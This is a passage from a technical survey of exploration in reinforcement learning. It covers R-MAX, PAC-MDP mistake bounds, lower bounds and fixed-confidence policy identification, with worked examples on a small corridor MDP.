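Even when every test is necessary, doing them in the wrong order can waste steps. *Explicit Planning for Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Tang and Yao, 2019) looks for the order that takes the fewest steps when an agent has to try each action a given number of times. One of the paper's examples is a tower with h floors. The agent climbs on one side and can cross over at any floor. On the other side, each floor has a bandit with several arms, and pulling any arm moves the agent down one floor.

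The best plan is to climb to the top every time and pull one arm on each floor on the way down. R-MAX goes to the nearest unexplored arm, so it finishes the floors from the bottom up and repeatedly passes through the finished ones. With 20 floors, two arms per floor and ten pulls per arm, the best plan takes 800 steps and R-MAX takes 8,400.

Zhang and colleagues compute the best order by treating the remaining tries as part of the state and minimising the expected number of steps until none remain. This calculation needs the true transition probabilities, but the agent can start with estimates and update the plan as it learns. The number of combinations of remaining tries grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. Finding the best order is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, even when transitions are deterministic and each action needs at most one try.

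### Preferring the right policy

After a traverse, the agent still has to rank the policies correctly. In a chain, the value of going forward from state i is

V(i) = γ[p_i · V(i+1) + (1 − p_i) · V(i)], so V(i) = V(i+1) · γp_i/(1 − γ(1 − p_i)).

The value in state 1 is therefore the value at the goal multiplied by one such ratio for each state on the way. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, each ratio is 0.878 and the value at the goal is 10, so the value in state 1 is 10 × 0.878⁴ ≈ 5.94.

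The agent doesn't know p_i and uses its estimate p̂_i, the share of its tries that succeeded. Its estimated value for going forward is thus a product of noisy ratios. It knows the value of staying in state 1 and going back exactly, because neither the move nor the reward varies. When the large reward repeats, the agent outputs the always-forward policy if

(r_G/(1 − γ)) · Π γp̂_i/(1 − γ(1 − p̂_i)) > r_D/(1 − γ),

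where r_G is the large reward and r_D the distracting one.

An exact calculation would treat the number of successes in each state as a binomial variable and go through all combinations. The corridor with m = 10 has about 840,000 combinations, and a chain of 40 states has far too many to go through. Zhang and colleagues instead use an approximation. The estimated value is a product, so its logarithm is a sum of many independent terms. That sum is roughly normal, which makes the estimated value roughly log-normal.

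They approximate the mean and variance of each ratio by

mean ≈ p_i/(p_i + C) and variance ≈ [C²/(p_i + C)⁴] · p_i(1 − p_i)/N_i,

where C = (1 − γ)/γ and N_i is the expected number of times the agent tries "forward" in state i. From these they calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the estimated value. The probability that the agent prefers the always-forward policy after a traverse is then about

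Φ([μ′ − ln(r_D/(1 − γ))]/σ′), with σ′² = ln(1 + σ²/μ²) and μ′ = ln μ − σ′²/2.

For the original corridor with m = 10, the estimated value has a mean of 5.94 and a standard deviation of 0.14. It only has to exceed 1, which it does with probability practically 1, so the success probability equals the traverse probability of 0.9999996. With the distracting reward raised to 0.58, the estimate has to exceed 5.80, about one standard deviation below its mean, so the probability falls to 0.84, the figure used earlier. Raising m to 40 increases it to 0.98.

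The formula treats the number of tries in each state as fixed and the number of successes as random. Under the R-MAX rule, the number of successes is nearly fixed and the number of tries varies. In state 4 of the corridor, for example, the agent needs 10 or 11 successful moves. The variance of p̂_i is about the same either way, but its average is slightly high, about 0.81 instead of 0.80. This has almost no effect on the estimated value, because the inverse of each ratio, 1 + C/p̂_i, is a constant plus a multiple of the number of tries, and its average is correct.

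The shape of the log-normal distribution can matter more. It has a long tail of high values, so its median is below its mean. If the mean is correct and σ′ is 0.5, the estimate is too low in 60 percent of runs. An agent comparing this policy with a marginally worse one whose value it knows exactly would choose the worse one in most runs.

In *Log-normality and Skewness of Estimated State/Action Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Zhang, Tang and Yao later showed that values estimated from the agent's model of the MDP are weighted sums of log-normal quantities, one for each path. The resulting skew can differ between actions, so the agent may favour an inferior action whose value it is more likely to overestimate. The evidence that this matters in practice was limited at first. In the reviews that NIPS published, one reviewer called the experiments "very small and contrived", and another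 found it unclear whether the result carried over to agents that estimate values without a model.

In a later doctoral thesis, *Model-based reinforcement learning with small sample size*, Zhang (2021) ran systematic experiments and found that the bias in estimated values is significant when the agent has few samples, and sometimes severe enough to ruin learning. Zhang proposes resampling the data, both to correct the bias and to choose between policies by a vote. The log-normal formula is therefore least reliable when m is small, which is also when users would most like to save steps.

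### Comparing predictions with runs

Zhang and colleagues tested each part of the calculation with 1,000 runs per setting on all four types of chain, using a discount factor of 0.998. For the traverse probability, they used 40 states with p = 0.3 and varied m from 5 to 15, which should raise the probability from about 0.001 to 0.83 according to the formula. They also varied the length from 10 to 60 states with m = 10, and repeated the first test with values of p drawn at random between 0.3 and 0.7. The observed frequencies were close to the predictions throughout, with no statistically significant difference.

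With 1,000 runs, the standard error of an observed frequency is at most 0.016, so errors of more than a few percentage points would have been visible. The agreement is expected, since the formula follows directly from the R-MAX rule.

The visit counts involve more approximation. In chains of 15 states with p = 0.3 and m = 15, the formula predicts about 53 tries of "forward" in every state if a wrong action moves the agent back one state and the reward repeats. If a wrong action sends the agent back to the start, the formula predicts about 700 tries in state 1, falling linearly to 53 in state 14. The observed averages followed both patterns, and the spread of the estimates p̂_i also matched the prediction.

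In the harder test, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the estimated values are log-normal. They ran chains of 20 states with 13 values of m, which gives 52 groups of 1,000 runs across the four types. They excluded runs without a traverse and used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between an observed and a predicted cumulative distribution. At the 1 percent significance level, the test rejected the log-normal prediction in none of the 52 groups with p = 0.5 and in four of the 52 with random p.

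If the prediction were exact, four or more rejections in 52 tests would occur about once in 500 times, so the prediction has some real error. Three of the four rejections were in the chain where a wrong action moves the agent back one state and the goal action returns it to the start. Collecting the reward again there requires another walk through the whole chain, so the estimated value isn't a simple product and the log-normal form is less justified.

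The test can also miss an error of several percentage points in the predicted success probability, which is one point on this cumulative distribution. With 1,000 runs, the test rejects only if the gap is about 0.05 or more.

In a final test on the chains, Zhang and colleagues raised the distracting reward until the agent had to estimate the optimal policy's value to be at least 99.3 percent of its true value. The success probability was close to 1 in the chain where wrong actions lead to the start and the reward repeats, but much lower in both chains where the goal action returns the agent to the start. With 20 states and p = 0.5, a 1 percent error in the product of ratios becomes an error of about 13 percent in the value of such a chain, because every later round trip repeats the error.

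At the same m, success was also more likely when wrong actions sent the agent to the start than when they set it back one state, because the extra steps gave it more data. For chains whose goal action returns the agent to the start, the formulas at m = 8 give a success probability after a traverse of 0.62 if wrong actions also lead to the start and 0.56 if they set the agent back one state. But the first chain takes about 3,500 steps and the second fewer than 800. Raising m to 29 in the second chain reaches 0.62 in about 2,800 steps, so that chain is still easier.

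The predicted success probabilities were slightly too low, most visibly in the chain with three of the four rejections. Zhang and colleagues suggest this happened because the planner stopped calculating once its values changed by less than a millionth, so it couldn't always distinguish close alternatives and sometimes chose the right policy by luck.

### Reducing a maze to a chain

Few real problems are chains, so the user must first reduce the problem to one. In the maze with traps, the chain along the best route has 11 cells. Wrong actions in every second cell lead to a trap and back to the start, while those in the other cells waste one step. Zhang and colleagues derive new visit counts for this mixture and compare their predictions with runs in the full maze for m from 8 to 20. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejected none of the predictions.

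The observed values varied slightly more than predicted, mainly at the extremes, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the cells they left out. The difference is unimportant for a user who wants to know whether success is more likely than not, but it could matter for one who wants a success probability of 0.99, because the remaining 1 percent lies in the part of the distribution where the prediction is weakest.

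The reduction also removes alternative routes. In the maze, the agent can get from the fourth cell to the fifth directly or by a short detour through two other cells. If all m direct attempts fail, an agent in the reduced chain never finds the fifth cell, while an agent in the maze can still reach the goal by the detour. The difference hardly matters for strict success, since the output policy isn't optimal in either case. But if the user would accept the detour, the chain formula underestimates the success probability.

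Zhang and colleagues chose the cells by hand and acknowledge that they have no rigorous definition of the reduction and no algorithm for it. The maze suits this approach because its best route is easy to see. In an unfamiliar environment, the user would have to guess the route that the agent is supposed to discover.

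## Counting mistakes instead of steps: the sample complexity of exploration

Most theorists have looked for guarantees that hold in every MDP of a given size, whatever its probabilities, rather than predicting success in one known MDP. Such guarantees can't ensure a policy that is good in every state after a fixed number of steps, because some states may take arbitrarily long to reach. Kakade solved this by counting only the steps on which the agent does badly.

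### The definition

Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, state the measure as follows. Let s_t be the agent's state at step t, and let A_t be the algorithm's policy at that moment, which includes any exploring and learning it would still do. Step t is a mistake if

V^(A_t)(s_t) < V*(s_t) − ε.

The sample complexity of exploration is the number of mistakes an algorithm makes over an infinitely long run. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this number stays below some polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1−γ). The same polynomial has to work for every MDP.

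A step counts as a mistake when the agent's plan is faulty, even if its next action is right. Suppose an agent in state 1 of the corridor goes forward but would turn back each time it reached state 3. Going forward is right, but the agent would never earn anything by following this plan, so the step is a mistake.

Strehl and colleagues point out that the definition does not limit when the mistakes happen or how bad each one is. Valiant's learner, by contrast, makes all its errors before it returns a result. The definition is closer to the mistake-bound model that Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988, in which a learner makes a series of predictions and may be wrong only a limited number of times.

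The idea developed over about fifteen years, beginning with Fiechter's agent, which could reset to a start state. Kearns and Singh's algorithm E3 ("explicit explore or exploit") needed no resets. It chose between two computed policies, one for earning reward in familiar states and another for leaving them. In discounted problems, it had to stop after a polynomial number of steps with a policy that was near-optimal from its current state. R-MAX replaced the two policies with a single optimistic one. Kakade then removed the assumptions about how quickly average rewards settle and counted mistakes instead, and Strehl and colleagues combined the proofs for several algorithms into one general argument.

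### Why R-MAX makes few mistakes

The proof for R-MAX has five steps, which we can illustrate on the corridor with γ = 0.9, using ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. No policy there can be worth more than V_max = 10. Rewards are fixed, so the agent only has to estimate transition probabilities.

**Known pairs.** A state-action pair is known once the agent has tried it m times. R-MAX plans with an estimated model that uses the observed frequencies for known pairs and gives every unknown pair the value V_max. The proof compares this model with an ideal model that uses the true probabilities for known pairs and is otherwise the same. The agent never has access to the ideal model.

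**Accurate estimates.** Let β be the total error in a pair's estimated probabilities, added up over all possible next states. After m tries, with probability at least 1 − δ′,

β ≤ √(2[ln(2^S − 2) + ln(1/δ′)]/m).

The samples are not strictly independent, since earlier outcomes influence whether the agent tries the pair again. The inequality still holds because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

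**Accurate values.** A policy has similar values in two models with similar probabilities (the simulation lemma). Values lie between 0 and V_max, so an error of β shifts the expected value of the next state by at most βV_max/2. This shift can occur at every step, and discounting limits the total to γβV_max/(2(1−γ)). In the corridor, this bound is 45β.

**Optimism.** The best policy in the ideal model has a value of at least V*, because the model is identical to the real MDP except that unknown state-action pairs have the highest possible value.

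**Explore or exploit.** The agent follows the policy π that is best in the estimated model. Its behaviour in the real MDP matches its behaviour in the ideal model until it tries an unknown pair, which theorists call an escape. Let e be the largest error from the simulation lemma, and let H be the number of steps after which all remaining rewards together are worth less than e. If P is the probability of an escape within H steps, then

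V^A(s) ≥ V^π_ideal(s) − e − V_max·P
≥ V^π_estimated(s) − 2e − V_max·P
≥ V^π*_estimated(s) − 2e − V_max·P
≥ V^π*_ideal(s) − 3e − V_max·P
≥ V*(s) − 3e − V_max·P.

The first line allows for the rewards after step H and for the value lost in an escape. The second and fourth lines follow from the simulation lemma, the third from π being the best policy in the estimated model, and the last from optimism. If e = ε/4 and P is at most e/V_max, the total loss is at most ε and the step is not a mistake. In the corridor, e is 0.125 and H is 42, so whenever the agent makes a mistake, it has a more than 1.25 percent chance of trying an unknown pair within the next 42 steps.

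This can't go on forever. Every escape adds a try to an unknown pair, and a pair stops being unknown after m tries, so there are at most SAm escapes. The number of mistakes is then at most about

SAm · H · V_max/e.

This argument still holds for the pit in the earlier example. The pit's two actions may stay unknown forever, but the agent's probability of falling in on its way up the corridor is about one in 800,000. This is far below 1.25 percent, so the agent's ignorance of the pit never causes a mistake outside it.

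### Sharing out the failure probability

The argument fails if any pair's estimate is too inaccurate, or if the agent is so unlucky that escapes happen much less often than their probabilities suggest. The union bound limits the chance that anything goes wrong:

P(F₁ or F₂ or … or F_k) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(F_k).

It holds however the events depend on each other, so the proof only has to give each event a share of δ. For the corridor, we can split δ = 0.05 equally between the escapes and the ten pairs, so each pair gets δ′ = 0.0025. The simulation lemma requires β to be at most 0.125/45, or about 0.0028. Solving the inequality for m gives about 2.4 million tries of each action, and therefore at most about 82 billion mistakes.

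Dividing δ among many events increases m relatively little, because m depends on each share only through its logarithm. Szita and Szepesvári (2010), in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds*, analyse a variant of R-MAX called Mormax that repeatedly re-estimates its model. They have to divide δ among all the re-estimations of every pair. In the corridor, each share is about a millionth of δ, but the division makes m less than five times as large.

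Unlike the exact sum over policies, the union bound can overstate the risk, because failure events may overlap. In the chain of 40 states with p = 0.3 and m = 10, the agent gets stuck at any particular state it reaches with probability 0.028. Summing this over 39 states gives 1.10, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The true probability of failing to traverse the chain is 0.67. With m = 19, the sum is 0.044 and the true probability is 0.043. The union bound is thus almost exact when failures are rare, and it is not the main reason theoretical values of m are so large.

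### Upper and lower bounds

In general, the accuracy conditions require m to grow as S·V_max²/(ε²(1−γ)²). Substituting this into the count of mistakes, with V_max = 1/(1−γ), gives the R-MAX bound in the first row below. The other upper bounds are for Delayed Q-learning, Mormax, and a confidence-interval algorithm that *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2012) analyses. Delayed Q-learning stores a value for each state-action pair instead of a model. All entries omit constants and logarithms.

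| Source | Result | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Strehl and colleagues | upper bound, R-MAX | S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) |
| Strehl and colleagues | upper bound, Delayed Q-learning | SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) |
| Szita and Szepesvári | upper bound, Mormax | SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁶) |
| Lattimore and Hutter | upper bound, at most two next states per pair | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) |
| Strehl and colleagues | lower bound, restricted class of algorithms | SA/ε² |
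| Lattimore and Hutter | lower bound, all algorithms | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) |

The exponents strongly affect how fast the bounds grow. When γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the Mormax bound grows by a factor of a million and Lattimore and Hutter's bound grows by a factor of a thousand. Halving ε multiplies the R-MAX bound by 8, the Delayed Q-learning bound by 16, and both the Mormax bound and Lattimore and Hutter's bound by 4.

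Mormax saves a factor of S because an agent can plan with only the average value of the next state, which is a single number, instead of the whole transition distribution. R-MAX calculates the values from the same data as the probabilities, so their errors may reinforce each other. To avoid this, Mormax collects a fresh batch of m samples for a pair after it has calculated the values, and changes the model only if the pair's value has fallen noticeably. It throws the old samples away. Szita and Szepesvári call this strange and say it is unclear whether discarding data is necessary.

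The saving also appears only in large problems. For the corridor with the same ε and δ, their formula gives an m of about a billion, over 400 times the 2.4 million calculated above. With two actions per state, it gives the smaller m only when there are more than about 11,000 states.

Lattimore and Hutter improved the dependence on γ by taking variance into account. In a two-state example, they show that an error in a probability p changes the value by about 1/(1−γ)² times as much. The standard inequality assumes every probability is as hard to estimate as a coin toss, so it requires 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) samples. But the error is magnified by about 1/(1−γ)² only if p is above γ, so that the agent nearly always stays in its current state. Such a probability has a variance below 1 − γ, which removes one factor of 1/(1−γ) from the number of samples.

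Their upper bound assumes that each action has at most two possible next states and that the algorithm knows which they are. Without this assumption, they prove a bound with an additional factor of S. They also cite an unpublished 2011 result by Peter Auer, with (1−γ)⁴ in the denominator and without the additional factor of S.

The lower bound uses an MDP in which one action is slightly more likely than the others to lead to a long spell of reward. Finding that action is a bandit problem that takes on the order of 1/(ε²(1−γ)²) tries of each action. Before each decision, the agent waits for about 1/(1−γ) steps on average in a state where its actions have no effect. If it is going to choose badly afterwards, each waiting step also counts as a mistake because its plan is already bad, and this adds the third factor of 1/(1−γ).

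Counting mistakes doesn't require the environment to be an MDP. In *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) consider an agent that knows only that its environment is one of N candidates, whose behavior may depend on the entire past in any way. The same situation may never occur twice, so the agent can't count how often it has tried each action in a given situation. Their algorithm instead rules out candidates whose predicted rewards differ too much from the rewards it receives. It makes about N/(ε²(1−γ)³) mistakes, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a lower bound matches this.

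Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply these arguments to new kinds of problem. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Sample-Efficiency using Local Approximation* (2025) still gives SA·log(SA) as the best known growth of sample complexity with the number of states S and actions A, and seeks lower sample complexity in environments where some states are measurably close to each other. *EUBRL* (2025) proves a bound on the number of mistakes made by a Bayesian agent that uses its uncertainty to guide exploration.

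*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) deals with rewards that depend on the past, such as a door that gives a reward only if the agent has already fetched a key. A small automaton keeps track of the relevant history. R-MAX would have to learn every combination of state, action and automaton state. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 automaton states, that is 4,000 entries, each needing m tries. The paper's algorithm, QR-Max, learns the movements separately from the automaton, so only 400 entries need repeated tries. If the automaton is deterministic, another 1,000 entries need a single observation each.

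In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the agent doesn't always see its reward, and the time it needs also depends on the smallest non-zero probability of seeing it. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) uses known and unknown pairs in games where two players move at once. As in R-MAX, each unknown pair leads to a fictitious rewarding state. The planner assumes the least favourable transition probabilities that fit the data, so it reaches the unknown pairs even in the worst case. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines its basic guarantee by a number of episodes, which the next section covers.

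### Few mistakes, but no good policy

An agent can make very few mistakes and still take an extremely long time to find a policy that is good in every state. Suppose an agent has learned the corridor, and each time it collects the large reward in state 5 there is a one-in-a-million chance that it lands in a side room with two doors. The left door leads back to state 5 and is worth 0.9 · 10 = 9, and the right door leads to state 1 and is worth 0.9 · 5.94 = 5.35. The agent takes the right door on its first visit, the left door on its second, and the better one from then on.

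With ε = 0.5, this agent makes one mistake, on its first visit to the room. While it is in the corridor, the room changes the value of its plan by less than 0.0001, so its steps there count as near-optimal. But it needs two visits to try both doors, which takes two million steps on average. After 100,000 steps it has tried the left door in only about 0.5 percent of runs, so its success probability, as Zhang and colleagues define it, is at most about 0.5 percent. If the chance of entering the room were one in a trillion, the agent would need two trillion steps on average and would still make one mistake. The wait can also be infinite, as it is for an agent that has settled in state 5 without ever falling into the pit near the start.

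Some papers describe PAC-MDP in ways that this example contradicts. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (Kawaguchi, 2016) describes it as requiring near-optimal behaviour at every step after a polynomial exploration time. The agent above usually makes its mistake after hundreds of thousands of steps, and the polynomial is not allowed to depend on the chance of entering the room. The paper on monitored MDPs describes PAC-MDP as requiring an algorithm to find an ε-optimal policy in polynomial time. If this policy has to be near-optimal in every state, no algorithm can reliably find one here, because it would have to choose a door before seeing the room.

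Zhang and colleagues object to the measure because good steps often cost as much as bad ones. This is true of a robot in a laboratory, where every hour of operation costs money and the aim is to produce a finished policy. But if the agent is already doing useful work, its good steps are worth what they cost, and not knowing about a room it enters once in a million steps does little harm. Even then, the user can't tell from a bound on mistakes when the last one has happened.

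### Millions of tries in theory, ten in practice

With the 2.4 million tries of each action that the proof requires, the R-MAX rule would take about 45 million steps to explore the corridor. With m = 10, a typical choice in practice, it takes 190 steps and almost always finds the optimal policy. Zhang and colleagues call this a dilemma because users must give up either the guarantee or the efficiency, and most give up the guarantee.

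They also call PAC bounds "asymptotic", which is misleading. An asymptotic result describes what happens in the limit, like the classic proof that Q-learning eventually finds the optimal values, and promises nothing after any finite amount of experience. A PAC-MDP bound holds for a particular ε and δ and limits the mistakes to a finite number. Papers often state it in a notation that hides constants, but the constants exist. Szita and Szepesvári print theirs:

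m = [1800γ²V_max²/(ε²(1−γ)²)] · ln(144γS²A²V_max/(δε(1−γ))).

Mormax then makes at most 12·m·S·A·H² mistakes plus smaller terms, where H is (1/(1−γ)) · ln(5V_max/ε). For the corridor with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 260 trillion mistakes, which is finite but far too loose to help plan an experiment.

The bounds are not useful for small m for the same reason. In the corridor, the calculation for R-MAX requires m to be about 609,000/ε². With fewer than about 6,100 tries per action, the ε it can guarantee is above 10, the highest value any policy could have, so every policy would meet the guarantee. Kawaguchi ran into this problem in experiments on a five-state chain with γ = 0.95, where no value can exceed 20 and a guarantee with ε of 20 or more rules out no policy. Two established algorithms did reasonably well there, but only with settings that gave up their guarantees.

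Much of the excess comes from the simulation lemma, which has to cover the worst MDP. If all four slipping probabilities in the corridor are off by 0.001, the lemma allows for an error of 0.09 in the value. The actual error is 0.0036, about 25 times smaller. Since m grows with the square of the required accuracy, this alone makes m about 600 times too large. The agent also needs only to rank the policies correctly, not to know their exact values.

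Szita and Szepesvári call such bounds "extremely conservative", and Strehl and colleagues see them as useful mainly for guiding the design of better algorithms. Tighter analysis has lowered the bounds somewhat. For the corridor with ε = 0.1, the original R-MAX proof required roughly a trillion tries, while the calculation above requires about 61 million, although the two proofs define value slightly differently.

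Prior knowledge can reduce the number of pairs that need exploring. Strehl and colleagues let the user supply an upper limit on the value of each pair, and their bound for R-MAX counts only pairs whose limit is at least V*(s) − ε. Suppose the agent knows that "back" leads to state 1, and that it needs at least four steps to get from there to state 5. Going back from state 2 or beyond then has a value of at most 0.9⁵ · 10 = 5.90. The optimal value in those states is at least 6.77, so with ε = 0.5 the agent never has to test "back" there, which leaves six of the ten pairs to explore.

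Theory also justifies a small m when actions have fixed outcomes. Kakade shows that one try of each action is then enough. An agent judged by its reward over T steps behaves suboptimally on at most SAT steps, and no algorithm can improve on this in general by more than a constant factor. Many practical tasks are nearly deterministic, which may be one reason 10 or 20 tries often suffice.

Kawaguchi proposes a weaker criterion than comparison with the optimal policy. PAC-RMDP(h) compares the agent with the best it could do if h more observations of each pair brought its model as close to the truth as possible. The matching algorithm plans optimistically by adding h imaginary observations to each pair, all of them leading to the best possible next state. If "forward" in state 1 has succeeded in 8 of 10 tries and h is 8, the agent plans as if the success rate were 16/18, or 0.89. After 80 successes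 in 100 tries, it uses 88/108, or 0.81. This optimism fades in proportion to 1/n after n tries, whereas confidence intervals shrink only as 1/√n, so the agent stops exploring sooner.

For small h, the bound on the number of steps that fall short of the new benchmark grows as S²A/(ε³(1−γ)³), ignoring logarithmic factors. The corresponding bound for model-based interval estimation, a standard PAC-MDP algorithm, has (1−γ)⁶ in the denominator, which makes it larger by a factor of 8,000 at γ = 0.95. Averaged over 1,000 runs of the chain experiment, Kawaguchi's algorithm earned more reward per step than the four established algorithms it was compared with.

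But the benchmark is also easier to meet. With h = 0, it is the best value according to the agent's current model, which even an agent stuck in state 1 of the corridor achieves. If h is large enough, the criterion implies PAC-MDP, but the agent has to explore much more. The user still has to choose h, just as R-MAX users have to choose m.

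## Stopping when confident or stopping when the budget runs out

A user can't tell from a bound on mistakes when the agent has made its last one, so the bound is little help in deciding when to end the learning phase and use the result. In the fixed-confidence setting, the user chooses a failure probability δ, and the agent stops once it can guarantee its answer at that level. In the fixed-budget setting, the user chooses the number of steps, and the agent tries to minimize the failure probability.

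### Stopping with a guarantee

A fixed-confidence algorithm consists of an exploration rule, a stopping time and an output policy π̂. The stopping time may depend only on data that the agent has already seen. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, call such an algorithm (ε, δ)-PAC for best-policy identification if

P(V^π̂(s₁) ≤ V*(s₁) − ε) ≤ δ

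in every MDP of a given class, for example all MDPs with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Its sample complexity is the number of episodes before it stops, good ones included.

The condition has to hold in every MDP of the class. An agent that always outputs "go forward everywhere" is right in the corridor without taking a step, but it fails in an MDP where going back is better. A valid algorithm has to use its data to rule out such MDPs.

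Stopping when confident is harder than running an ordinary significance test. Suppose an agent alternates between two arms and stops as soon as a 95 percent confidence interval for their difference excludes zero. If the arms are almost equally good, the interval will almost certainly exclude zero at some point by chance, and the agent will choose the wrong arm nearly half the time. A valid stopping rule needs intervals that hold at all times simultaneously. For K arms, Kaufmann gives an evidence threshold β of about ln(K·ln(t)/δ) after t pulls. With two arms and δ = 0.02, the threshold rises only from 6.1 at 100 pulls to 7.2 at a million.

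The form of the test matters more. One rule computes a separate interval for each arm and stops when the leading arm's interval lies above the other. With n pulls per arm and a reward variance of σ², this rule requires the averages to differ by 2√(2σ²β/n). A likelihood-ratio test of the difference requires a gap of only √(4σ²β/n), so it stops after about half as many pulls.

In an MDP, the agent can keep track of all the MDPs that are plausible given its data. An algorithm called BPI-UCRL, which Kaufmann describes in *From regret to PAC RL* (2025), calculates an upper bound U on the optimal value and a lower bound L on the value of the policy it would output. It explores with the policy that has the highest upper bound and stops when U − L ≤ ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true MDP is among the plausible ones throughout the run, and then

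V^π̂(s₁) ≥ L ≥ U − ε ≥ V*(s₁) − ε.

Such certificates are conservative. In the corridor with ten-step episodes and δ = 0.05, the standard bound still allows an error of up to 6.3 in an action's value after the agent has tried that action 100 times at the first step of an episode. The optimal policy earns only 5.0 per episode. Reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about a million tries.

### The hardest episodic problems

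Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove a lower bound using MDPs in which one decision among many is better than the rest. The agent starts in a waiting state, which it can leave at any time during roughly the first third of the episode. It then moves down a tree to a leaf and takes an action there. The action normally leads with equal probability to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step towards the end of the episode, or to a bad state, which gives none. One combination of leaving time, leaf and action makes the good state slightly more likely, by just enough that missing it lowers the expected total reward by 2ε.

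There are on the order of HSA combinations, and each episode tests only one. The proof compares each of these MDPs with a reference MDP that has no special combination. The two differ only when the agent tries that combination, and telling them apart is like detecting a coin whose bias is of order ε/H, which takes on the order of (H²/ε²) · ln(1/δ) tosses. In the reference MDP, the agent has no clue where to look, so it has to test nearly all the combinations this often. The expected number of episodes is therefore at least

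(1/3456) · (H³SA/ε²) · ln(1/δ),

for ε up to H/24 and δ up to 1/16. With 10 states, 2 actions, ten-step episodes, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,700 episodes. Without the constant, it would be about six million. If the transition probabilities can't change during the episode, the choice of moment no longer matters and the bound loses one factor of H.

BPI-UCRL needs at most about (H⁴SA/ε²) · ln(1/δ) episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. In *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (2020), Ménard and colleagues reduced H⁴ to H³ with BPI-UCBVI, which accounts for variances and uses a more complex stopping rule. The improved bound matches the lower bound, but their theorem covers only ε up to 1/S², which is one millionth for 1,000 states.

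An agent can also explore before it knows the rewards, so that it can later output a good policy for any reward function. Kaufmann gives a rate of (H³SA/ε²) · (ln(1/δ) + S) for this. With 10 states and δ = 0.05, preparing for every reward function takes about four times as many episodes as finding a good policy for one.

### One long run without resets

Wang (2026), in *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory*, studies learning without episodes, where the agent is never returned to the start. The agent has to find a policy whose long-run average reward is within ε of the best from every state. The difficulty depends on the diameter D, which is the expected number of steps the quickest route takes between the two states furthest apart. In the corridor, D is 5. Adding the pit, with its one-in-a-million chance, raises D to about 1.8 million. The pit matters because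 a policy that does the wrong thing there has an average reward of zero from that state.

A learner that can sample any state and action at will needs on the order of SAD/ε² samples in the worst case. Earlier bounds for a single run had D² in place of D, apparently because the agent must travel between states to collect samples. Wang proves that SAD/ε² samples also suffice in a single run, up to logarithmic factors, if each action has at most two possible next states and ε is at most 1/32. With more next states, the result requires a smaller ε, with ε² · min(S, D) ≤ 1.

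The algorithm avoids most of the travel by collecting samples roughly in proportion to how often the environment leads to each state. Wang illustrates this with two states, where the agent spends a share p/(1+p) of its time in the second. With p = 0.01, collecting the same number of samples from each state takes about 50 steps per sample, compared with one step when collecting them in proportion. Having fewer samples from a state that the agent rarely visits under any policy does little harm, because that state has little effect on the average reward.

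After each batch, the agent computes a lower bound on its policy's average reward and an upper bound on the best possible average reward. It stops if the two bounds are within ε of each other and otherwise tries a larger batch. The agent doesn't need to know D in advance. Earlier algorithms that could sample at will needed to know the span, which measures how much total reward an agent can lose in the long run by starting in a bad state. Kaufmann gives a three-state example in which a tiny change in one reward can raise the span from 0.5 to about 500, so an agent can't reliably estimate the span first.

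### Good enough instead of best

Often the user only needs a policy that beats a known standard, such as an existing medical treatment. *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Li and Cheung, 2026) calls this problem good-policy identification. Given a threshold μ₀, the agent must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy worth at least μ₀ if one exists and "none" otherwise. If the optimal value equals μ₀, the expected stopping time is infinite, because no finite amount of data can show which side of the threshold the optimal value lies on.

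The two answers take very different numbers of episodes. If a good policy exists, the part of Li and Cheung's bound that grows with ln(1/δ) is proportional to H²/(V* − μ₀)², whatever the number of states and actions. If none exists, it is proportional to H⁴SA/(V* − μ₀)². To give a positive answer, the agent finds a promising candidate at low confidence, then runs it repeatedly and checks its average reward. Finding the candidate takes more episodes in a larger MDP, but this number doesn't depend on δ. To answer "none", the agent has to explore the whole MDP at high confidence, because the answer is a claim about all policies. Lower bounds confirm that the factor SA is unavoidable in this case.

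Suppose the threshold in the ten-step corridor is 4.0. The agent proposes always going forward, which earns 5.0 on average. By a standard inequality, an average of 5.0 over 150 test episodes is enough to certify the policy at δ = 0.05, and 691 episodes are enough at δ = 0.000001.

Li and Cheung tested their algorithm, BEE-GPI, on chains of four states with five thresholds and 20 runs per setting. It stopped after fewer episodes than BPI-UCRL at every threshold, even though they gave BPI-UCRL the exact value of V* − μ₀ as its ε. A good policy existed in every test, so the results don't show how long BEE-GPI takes to report that there is none.

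### Spending a fixed budget

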